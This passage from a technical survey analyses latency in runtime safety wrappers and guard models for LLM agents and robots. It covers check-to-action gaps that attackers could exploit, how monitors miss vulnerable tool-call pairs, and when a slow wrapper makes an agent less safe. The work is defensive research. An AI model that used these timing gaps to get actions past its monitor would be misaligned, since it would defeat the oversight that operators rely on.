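If changes occur at random, on average once every T seconds, the probability of at least one change during a gap of t seconds is 1 − exp(−t/T). The table applies this formula to a file that colleagues change every five minutes on average.

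| Situation | Gap | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls merged into one | 0.08 s | 0.03% |
| Separate calls, no guard | 1.77 s | 0.6% |
| Separate calls with StepGuard | 2.37 s | 0.8% |
| Separate calls with TRIAD | 6.87 s | 2.3% |
| User gives permission after ten minutes | 600 s | 86% |

The probability of an accidental change during a short gap is almost proportional to the gap's length, so halving the delay roughly halves that risk. This doesn't hold for deliberate changes, because someone who wants to exploit the gap can choose the moment, and even a short gap may be enough.

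### Finding the risky pairs of calls

Operating systems have had this problem for decades, and programmers know several ways to protect a check and the action that depends on it. Lilienthal and Hong point out that these methods assume a fixed program. An agent decides which calls to make for each request, so programmers can't mark the risky pairs of calls in advance.

The two authors therefore tried to find the pairs automatically. They gave GPT-4o the descriptions of every possible pair of tools and asked whether the first could serve as a check for the second. At run time, a monitor compares the agent's calls with the resulting list and, if it finds a match, stops the call and alerts the user. The monitor found 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14 per cent of those in the agent's own plans. It performed poorly because it had information only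 about what each tool does, not about what the user had asked for.

A language model also rewrote the user's request so that the agent would check the current state immediately before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53 out of 66. The requests were so specific that they left the agent little choice of tools.

With the rewriting, the monitor and merged calls together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, a difference of about three runs in a set of 66 tasks. Why the initial share was only 12 per cent is also unclear, since 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The figure may include only the vulnerabilities that the monitor found, because 14 per cent of 55 is about 8, and 8 out of 66 is 12 per cent. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs, and the improvement provides little information about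 them.

### A short recheck before execution

A wrapper can detect that the report has changed without repeating the whole check. When the agent reads the report, the wrapper can record the file's version number or a fingerprint computed from its contents. Just before the email goes out, the wrapper compares the recorded value with the current one. If they match, the old verdict still applies; otherwise, the guard model has to check again. The comparison needs no language model, so it can take milliseconds.

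The wrapper has to record the value when the agent reads the file. If it waits until the guard model has finished, it may record the version with the salary figures as the approved one.

A short gap remains between the recheck and the action. The recheck covers only what the wrapper has recorded. If the agent based its decision on ten web pages, the wrapper has to compare all ten, and some pages change with every visit because they show the time or an advertisement. A strict comparison would then reject every action, while a looser one needs a way to decide which changes matter.

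Frequent changes can also keep the wrapper from finishing. If a full check takes t seconds and changes arrive at random, T seconds apart on average, the wrapper needs an average of exp(t/T) checks to get one that finishes without a change. With a 5-second check and a change every five minutes on average, the first check almost always succeeds. With a change every two seconds, the wrapper needs about 12 checks, or a minute of checking for every action.

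### Operations that fail if the state has changed

A conditional operation closes the remaining gap by leaving the comparison to the service that carries out the action. The agent sends a command such as "replace this file, but only if it is still version 17". The service compares the version and replaces the file in one indivisible step, so no other change can happen between the two. If a colleague has already created version 18, the command fails and the agent has to read the file again.

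This works only if the service offers such commands and the condition concerns something that the same service controls. A file server can protect a change to its own file but not the email to the client, because the mail server has no record of which version of the report is current. Many agent tasks combine services like this, such as when an agent reads an invoice in one system and pays it in another.

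The version number must also cover every condition that made the action safe. A payment command that depends only on the account balance can still go through after the supplier has cancelled the invoice. A failed command adds delay, because the agent has to plan again and the guard model has to check the new plan.

### Locks

Locking the file prevents other programs from changing it from the moment the agent reads it until the action is complete, provided that they all respect the lock. The guard model's verdict then cannot become out of date, however long the model takes.

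Locking a file delays everyone else who needs it. If the agent locks a file for a whole TRIAD step of 6.98 s, the file can go through at most about 500 such steps per hour. If the guard model triggers a permission request while the user is away, nobody can edit the file until the user returns. Locks therefore usually expire after a set time, after which the wrapper must treat the verdict as out of date. Two agents can also block each other if each has locked a file that the other needs.

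An agent can lock only what its user controls. It can lock a document in its user's company folder, but not another company's web page, a share price or an incoming message.

### Merging the check and the action

Lilienthal and Hong also combined risky pairs of tools into single tools. The agent makes one call, and a program reads the state and acts on it without returning to the language model in between. Across the test tasks, this cut the average gap between reading and acting by 95 per cent, from 1.77 to 0.08 s.

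The paper describes the merged call as atomic, which means nothing can happen between its parts, but the measured gap is still 0.08 s. The gap disappears only if the underlying service treats both parts as one operation. The method also depends on the monitor to find the pairs, and the monitor missed 86 per cent of the vulnerable plans.

For a wrapped agent, merging also means that the guard model has to approve both parts beforehand, without seeing the information on which the second part depends. None of the guard models above can examine the result of the first part within 0.08 s, as even Llama Guard's three-token verdict took 0.15 s. If the merged tool reads a report and emails it, the email goes out without any check of the report for confidential figures.

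One way around this is to have the guard model take several seconds to examine the report and then attach conditions to its approval, such as "only if the file is still version 17 and the recipient is still the client". The merged tool then tests these conditions with fixed rules, which AgentSpec shows take practically no time. This is similar to the controllers that prepare a separate action for each possible delay. But the rules cover only the changes that the guard model included in its conditions.

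### Why reachable sets are hard to compute here

The delay-aware wrappers for cars and drones work because physical states change gradually. In 140 ms, a car at 20 m/s moves only about 2.8 m.

Anyone with permission to edit a file can replace a harmless text with a dangerous one in a single step, so the set of possible contents is as large after 0.08 s as after 8 s. A shorter delay makes a change less likely but does not limit its size. There is also no natural measure of distance between a safe document and an unsafe one, so the wrapper cannot calculate a margin. The probabilistic shields from earlier sections are also hard to apply here, because they need the probability of every possible next state.

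Reachability analysis still works when rules limit what others can do. Suppose an account contains €1,000 and two other people have cards for it, each with a daily limit of €200. Whatever they buy during the check, at least €600 remains, so the wrapper can safely approve any payment up to that amount. The €400 is a safety margin, like the extra metres in front of a wall. Permissions can shrink the set of reachable states further. If the agent works on a private copy of a file, which nobody else can change, the only reachable state is the present one until the agent merges its copy with the shared version.

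A household robot's wrapper can calculate the area a child in the kitchen could reach before a check finishes. If the child walks at 1 m/s and the check takes 5 s, the child could be anywhere within 5 m of where they started. In most kitchens this covers the whole floor, so the wrapper would have to stop the robot whenever a child was in the room.

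## When delay cancels the wrapper's safety advantage

A blocking wrapper delays every action it checks, including the safe ones. If an agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, these delays can cause more accidents than the wrapper prevents.

### Relative safety and absolute bounds

Relative safety means that the wrapped agent fails no more often than the same agent unwrapped. An absolute bound caps the wrapped agent's failure rate, for example at one crash per 1,000 flights. A wrapper can meet either standard without meeting the other. If a wrapper cuts a drone's crash rate from 5 to 1 per cent of flights, the drone is safer but still crashes ten times as often as the bound allows. If a wrapper raises a better drone's crash rate from 1 in 100,000 flights to 1 in 10,000, the drone stays within the bound even though the wrapper causes most of the crashes.

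In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) define three measures for evaluating a monitor. Safety Gain is the safety of the monitored system minus that of the same system without the monitor, and it can be negative. Residual Hazard is the safety of a system that makes no errors minus that of the monitored system. Availability Cost is the task performance lost because of the monitor. They stress that the results hold only for the agent and conditions tested.

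A wrapper that makes a clumsy controller safer may make a good one less safe, so engineers who replace the controller have to compare safety with and without the wrapper again. An absolute guarantee that covers every controller still holds.

The possible benefit is also limited. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that a wrapper cannot lower the probability of failure by more than the probability that the unwrapped agent would trigger an intervention. Until the first trigger, the agent behaves the same with or without the wrapper. If only 1 per cent of flights contain a trigger, the wrapper can prevent a crash in at most 1 per cent of flights, whereas a delay affects all of them.

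### The argument that a wrapper cannot do harm

It seems obvious that a wrapper cannot make an agent less safe. The argument has three premises:

1. The wrapper changes only unsafe actions.
2. Its fallback is no more likely to end in failure than the action it replaces.
3. The check takes no time.

Two copies of a drone fly through the same gusts, one with a wrapper and one without. The first and third premises imply that they follow the same path until the agent proposes an unsafe action. The second premise implies that the wrapped copy is no more likely to crash than the other from then on. This premise has to cover the rest of the flight, because a fallback that avoids one wall may steer the drone towards another.

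*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about reaching a goal. Its wrapper uses the agent's estimate of future reward to decide when a fallback should take over. According to the paper's analysis, the wrapped agent inherits the fallback's guarantee of reaching the goal and performs at least as well as it did without the wrapper.

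The first two premises can fail even without delay, because cautious checks reject safe actions and a fallback may be worse than the agent. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested wrappers on a simulated robot that pushes a cube through water with a jet. A run counted as safe if the cube reached a target region and stayed there. Without a wrapper, 57.8 per cent of runs were safe, compared with 18.2 per cent with a fixed wrapper trained in advance. In a second task, the fixed wrapper lowered the share of safe runs from 45.5 to 27.3 per cent.

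A version that updated its predictions at every step raised the rates to 80.2 and 63.6 per cent, so the fixed wrapper's poor predictions were probably the cause. This version also discarded very large corrections, since its model might be wrong. This rule reduces the wrapper's control over the agent in order to limit the harm the wrapper can do.

### How latency breaks the premises

The third premise is false for every real wrapper, and this can undermine the other two. A blocking check delays even the actions it approves unchanged, so the agent carries them out in a later state, where a safe action may no longer be safe. "Move 10 cm to the left" is harmless for a drone with a wall 40 cm to its left, but not if a gust pushes the drone to within 5 cm of the wall during the check.

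A late fallback can also be worse than no fallback. Miller and colleagues describe a system with a starting state, an intermediate state and a failure state. The nominal controller moves the system between the first two and never fails. The fallback keeps the system in the starting state if it takes over there, but causes a failure if it takes over in the intermediate state. Miller and colleagues use this example to show that a wrapper can be too cautious, because one without delay would never let the system leave the starting state. With a delay of one step, the same wrapper would allow the first move, then switch to the fallback in the intermediate state and cause a failure that the nominal controller would have avoided.

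Similarly, a car can brake safely before it pulls out to overtake, but braking may be dangerous once it is beside the other car with traffic approaching. Borquez's expanded tube reduces this danger by switching one control period early.

An old observation can also make the wrapper choose a bad replacement. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, wrapped models that control a simulated robot arm. The wrapper copies the simulator's state and tests the next half second of the proposed movement. If the movement would break a safety rule, the wrapper tests 15 others from the same model, and then two fallback motions if none is safe.

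Bolla added random errors to the object positions the wrapper used. At a median error of 2.35 mm, the wrapper still recognised nearly all dangerous proposals, but its rate of picking a safe alternative fell from 100 to 61 per cent. Random choice would have achieved 28 per cent. An object moving at 1 cm/s travels 2.35 mm in about a quarter of a second, so a delay of that length would produce a position error of the same size. The comparison is rough because errors from delay have a consistent direction, while the added errors were random. But it suggests that a late wrapper may fail to choose good corrections long before it fails to detect danger.

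Dall'Anese (2026), in *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design*, calculates how far a lagging wrapper can stray from an ideal one. The applied correction z follows the ideal correction s according to

ε · dz/dt = −z + s

so after a sudden change in s, z makes up 63 per cent of the difference within a time ε. If the wrapper's measurements are exact, the lasting gap between z and s is at most

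εLN/(1 − εLb)

Here L is the highest rate at which the ideal correction changes with the state, N is the highest speed of the system under the ideal wrapper, and b is the strength of the control. If Lb is 2 per second, raising the lag from 0.1 to 0.4 s makes this limit 16 times as large, and at 0.5 s or more there is no limit. Dall'Anese notes that the lagging wrapper does not guarantee safety in general. The calculation compares the lagging wrapper with an ideal one, so a separate comparison is needed to tell whether it is still better than no wrapper.

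### The break-even latency of a blocking wrapper

Suppose a fraction p of an agent's actions are hazardous and always cause a crash when carried out. The rest are safe if carried out immediately. Without a wrapper, the crash rate per action is p.

A blocking wrapper detects a share d of the hazardous actions. With probability q(τ), its correction comes too late because the system has already failed during the latency τ. With probability r(τ), waiting makes a safe action fail. The crash rate is then

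p(1 − d) + p·d·q(τ) + (1 − p)·r(τ)

The first term covers hazardous actions that the wrapper misses, the second covers late corrections, and the third covers safe actions that fail because of the wait. This sum is lower than p only if

p·d·(1 − q(τ)) > (1 − p)·r(τ)

The left side is the rate of crashes prevented, and the right side is the rate of crashes caused. The break-even latency is the value of τ at which they are equal.

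The hovering drone has noise of 0.2 m/√s and no drift. One action in 100 is hazardous, and the wrapper detects 90 per cent of hazardous actions. The drone is 0.2 m from the edge when the agent proposes a hazardous action and 0.4 m away when it proposes a safe one. The first-passage formula gives q and r from these values. The table shows the wrapped drone's crashes per 100,000 actions, compared with 1,000 for the unwrapped drone.

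| Latency | Hazard missed | Correction too late | Safe action delayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100 | 1 | 0 | 101 |
| 0.2 s | 100 | 23 | 1 | 124 |
| 0.4 s | 100 | 102 | 155 | 357 |
| 0.5 s | 100 | 142 | 463 | 705 |
| 0.56 s | 100 | 163 | 745 | 1,008 |

The wrapped and unwrapped drones crash equally often at a latency just below 0.56 s. At that latency, the wrapper still corrects 82 per cent of detected hazards in time, but there are 99 safe actions for every hazardous one, so a failure rate of only 0.75 per cent among the safe actions cancels the benefit. At 0.8 s, the wrapped drone crashes almost three times as often as the unwrapped one.

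In this model, the unwrapped drone reacts instantly. If the agent itself takes half a second to decide, some safe actions fail even without a wrapper, and the wrapper causes only the additional failures. The wrapper then breaks even at a total delay of 0.63 s, so it can add only 0.13 s.

The model also assumes that the drone merely hovers in the gusts while it waits, that a fallback that starts in time always works, and that false alarms do no harm. A controller that keeps steering the drone back to its position during the wait would reduce r and allow a longer check. An imperfect fallback or harmful false alarms would shorten the break-even latency.

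### A safer agent tolerates less delay

The break-even latency falls as the agent improves:

| Share of hazardous actions | Break-even latency |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 s |
| 1% | 0.56 s |
| 0.1% | 0.36 s |
| 0.01% | 0.26 s |

A wrapper with a latency of 0.4 s therefore makes an agent safer if one in 100 of its proposals is hazardous, but less safe if only one in 1,000 is. The wrapper has fewer crashes to prevent in the second case, but the delay is about as dangerous.

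The break-even delay falls from 0.56 to 0.15 s if the drone is only 0.2 m from the edge for safe actions as well as unsafe ones. Doubling the noise while keeping the original distances reduces it to 0.14 s, because q and r depend on the margin divided by σ√τ.

Better detection makes little difference to the break-even latency. A perfect detector would raise it only to 0.57 s, and one that caught half of the hazards would lower it to 0.49 s. At short latencies, though, better detection is valuable because missed hazards cause most of the crashes.

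Mean latency can be misleading here as well. If 94 per cent of the checks take 0.2 s and the rest take 2 s, the mean is 0.31 s, far below 0.56 s. But the wrapped drone has about 1,080 crashes per 100,000 actions, more than it would have without the wrapper. Nearly all the crashes caused by waiting happen during the slow checks.

For a language-model agent, break-even may come much later. Suppose the agent emails files that colleagues change every five minutes on average, and one change in 20 makes the email harmful. The wrapper blocks every hazardous email it detects, so q is zero. With the same p and d, break-even is at about one minute, so a guard model that takes several seconds preserves most of the benefit. But if the wrapper waits ten minutes for the user's permission, about 9.5 per cent of the emails would do harm, compared with 1 per cent without a wrapper, unless it checks for changes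 just before sending.

### Concurrent checks and reversibility

A concurrent wrapper lets each action start while the check runs. Safe actions no longer wait, so r disappears. However, a hazardous action may cause harm before the verdict arrives, with probability h(τ). The wrapper therefore prevents crashes at a rate of p·d·(1 − h(τ)), which is above zero as long as the verdict sometimes arrives in time.

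Suppose a hazardous action sends the drone towards the edge at 0.5 m/s from 0.2 m away. The table shows the crashes per 100,000 actions for both kinds of wrapper.

| Latency | No wrapper | Blocking | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1,000 | 101 | 113 |
| 0.2 s | 1,000 | 124 | 272 |
| 0.4 s | 1,000 | 357 | 655 |
| 0.8 s | 1,000 | 2,847 | 935 |

Blocking is better up to a latency of about 0.52 s, because a hovering drone is safer than one already flying towards the wall. Beyond that, the concurrent wrapper is better. It becomes less useful as latency grows, but in this model it never does harm.

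False alarms can change that. Let f be the share of safe actions that the wrapper interrupts, and s the probability that an interruption causes a crash. The concurrent wrapper is then worthwhile only if

p·d·(1 − h(τ)) > (1 − p)·f·s

With f at 2 per cent and s at 10 per cent, the interruptions cause 198 crashes per 100,000 actions, and the break-even delay is about 0.53 seconds. A legged robot that falls when it stops mid-stride would have a high s.

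How quickly h rises depends on whether somebody can undo the action. Suppose an agent inserts a false figure into a shared document, and a concurrent check takes 5 s to detect it. If a colleague opens the document every five minutes on average, then in 98 per cent of cases the wrapper can restore the old version before anyone sees the mistake. If the agent had emailed the figure, a wrapper with an equally fast and accurate check could prevent none of the harm.

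Many actions are reversible only for a limited time. A deleted file may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, but the drone above has on average 0.4 s before it reaches the edge. Gao and colleagues note in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt at a physical task may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

A wrapper can let an action start if it will stay reversible for longer than the slowest check takes, and block it otherwise. For example, an email program that holds each message for ten seconds lets the user cancel it during that time. The designer has to classify actions in advance, which is harder when they interact. The wrapper can restore a document that contained a false figure, for instance, but it can't withdraw a payment that somebody made because of that figure.

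### What experiments have measured

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes tests that replay the same scenarios with and without a monitor and count how often the monitor prevented dangerous behaviour and how often it intervened unnecessarily. Few such comparisons include the time the check takes. No study seems to have lengthened a wrapper's check step by step until the wrapped and unwrapped agents failed equally often, so break-even latencies like those above have been calculated rather than measured.

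Bolla makes nearly the right comparison, except in how it treats time. It pairs each wrapped run with an unwrapped run that has the same task, object layout and random numbers, and it counts changes in both directions. Of 200 runs on one set of tasks, 50 changed from unsafe to safe with the wrapper and 3 changed from safe to unsafe, so the share of safe runs rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent.

The check took 0.3 to 0.4 s on average when the proposed movement was safe, and 5 to 8 s when it was not, while the arm moved for only 0.25 s per decision. The wrapper does not run in real time on this hardware, so the results exclude its latency. Some of the gain might remain on a real robot that stands still during the check, because objects on a table rarely move by themselves. That would be less likely if a person were working at the same table.

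Musau and colleagues let the simulation run during the check, although at only 0.61 times real speed. They tested three nominal controllers on a simulated race track in 36 settings, with five one-minute runs each. Collisions occurred in 81 of 180 runs without the wrapper and 22 of 180 with it. The wrapper reduced collisions in 22 settings, made no difference in 12 and increased them in 2. In six of the 22 improved settings, the difference was only one run, which could easily be due to chance.

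The two settings where the wrapper did harm were slow driving with and without obstacles on the track. As described earlier, only the wrapped cars collided, which is hard to explain by chance with ten runs of each kind. The fallback is a more likely cause than latency, because the car was driving at only 0.5 m/s, and even at 1.5 m/s, the highest speed tested, it would travel less than 4 cm during a 25 ms check. The experiment shows that a wrapper can reduce safety, but it provides little evidence about long delays.

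Tests on real machines automatically include latency. Kochdumper et al. and Narasimhan et al. ran such tests on small cars. The shield did better in both, but the cars drove slowly and neither test varied how long the check took.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) varied delay by giving several wrappers for a simulated humanoid robot outdated obstacle positions, and compared the wrappers with one another. The potential field method, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, became much less safe when distance measurements were noisy but had the fewest collisions when they were late. These preliminary results suggest that testing with noisy but up-to-date data can lead developers to choose the wrong wrapper for a system with delays.

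### A clock that does not stop

A fair test of relative safety has to keep the environment moving during the check. If the simulator is too slow for real time, the tester can measure how long each check takes and advance the simulation by that amount before the verdict takes effect. Whatever would control the real machine during the wait has to control the simulated one too. For Bolla's wrapper, at 20 steps per second, a 5 s check would mean simulating 100 more steps. The simulators used by Bolla and by Tabbara and colleagues instead paused during each check.

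The wrapper's running time has to be measured on the computer that the finished machine will use, while its other programs are running. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a wrapper around a robot-arm model takes 19.3 ms to find the objects, 9.1 ms to measure their distance, 9.4 ms to identify the target and 11.4 ms to solve the safety problem. The total is 49.2 ms, just within the control period of 50 ms.

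The arm's model needs another 243 ms for every eight actions, or about 30 ms per action, and the paper concludes that the system keeps up with the control rate. If all four stages run at every step, the system can keep up only if the model runs in parallel with them. The first of the eight actions also has to wait the full 243 ms, which the per-action average doesn't show. A real-time test would show whether that wait matters.

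Tail latencies need to be measured per check. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tests a wrapper for adaptive cruise control and reports the median, 95th percentile, 99th percentile and maximum computing time for whole episodes of 500 steps. The average episode took 1.03 s. One 300 ms check would raise this to 1.33 s, still below the 95th percentile of 1.42 s, so the episode would look normal even though one command came far too late. The paper states that its timings apply only to the computer used, not to target hardware.

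### Baselines that separate delay from detection

The unwrapped agent has to run in the same scenarios, on the same clock and with its own reaction time. Pairing the runs, as Bolla does, shows how many crashes the wrapper causes and how many it prevents. At break-even, the wrapper causes as many crashes as it prevents, though in different runs.

Two artificial wrappers would help to explain the result. The first approves every action after the same delay as the real wrapper, which isolates the harm from waiting. The second isolates the benefit of detection by giving the real wrapper's verdicts instantly, which is possible in a paused simulator. For the drone with a latency of 0.4 s, the first wrapper would have 1,155 crashes per 100,000 actions and the second would have 100, compared with 1,000 for the unwrapped drone and 357 for the real wrapper. Engineers could use these figures to decide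 whether to work on speed or accuracy.

Crashes are rare, so the test has to be large. At a delay of 0.4 s, 1,000 pairs of actions would contain about eight crashes that the wrapper prevents and one or two that it causes. Testers can start more of the runs close to hazards and then weight the results by how often such situations occur in normal use. They can also use these runs to see whether checks take longer in difficult scenes.

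A slow wrapper should also have to outperform a simple, fast one. The drone crashes 278 times per 100,000 actions with a wrapper that detects 99 per cent of hazards in 0.4 s, but 124 times with one that detects only 90 per cent in 0.2 s. Both are much safer than no wrapper, so a test against only the unwrapped baseline would not reveal that the more accurate wrapper is the worse choice.

Bolla's results include such a comparison, but without accounting for latency. A simpler version skipped the search through the model's other proposals and tried only the two fallback motions. Its safety rate came within 0.8 percentage points of the full wrapper's on one set of tasks and within 3.5 on another. It has to simulate at most three movements instead of 18, which at 0.3 to 0.4 s each would take about a second instead of 5 to 8 s. This is still too slow for the arm, but the simpler version could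 well be safer once latency is counted.

Some wrappers are much faster. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes one that slows a robot along its planned path when a person is nearby. Each safety step takes 0.20 ms on average, compared with 0.64 ms for a wrapper based on a control barrier function. In tests on a real robot, the task success rate was about 80 per cent with and without the wrapper.

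The comparison has to include task success, because a wrapper that stops the machine all the time prevents most accidents. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied the measures of Guerin and colleagues to a vision system for landing aircraft. Three monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an Availability Cost of about 0.3. Each added monitor increased both the safety gain and the Availability Cost. The monitors were tested on a set of images, so their speed did not affect these figures. On an approaching aircraft, running monitors one after another would also add latency, so the third might reduce safety more than it improves it.
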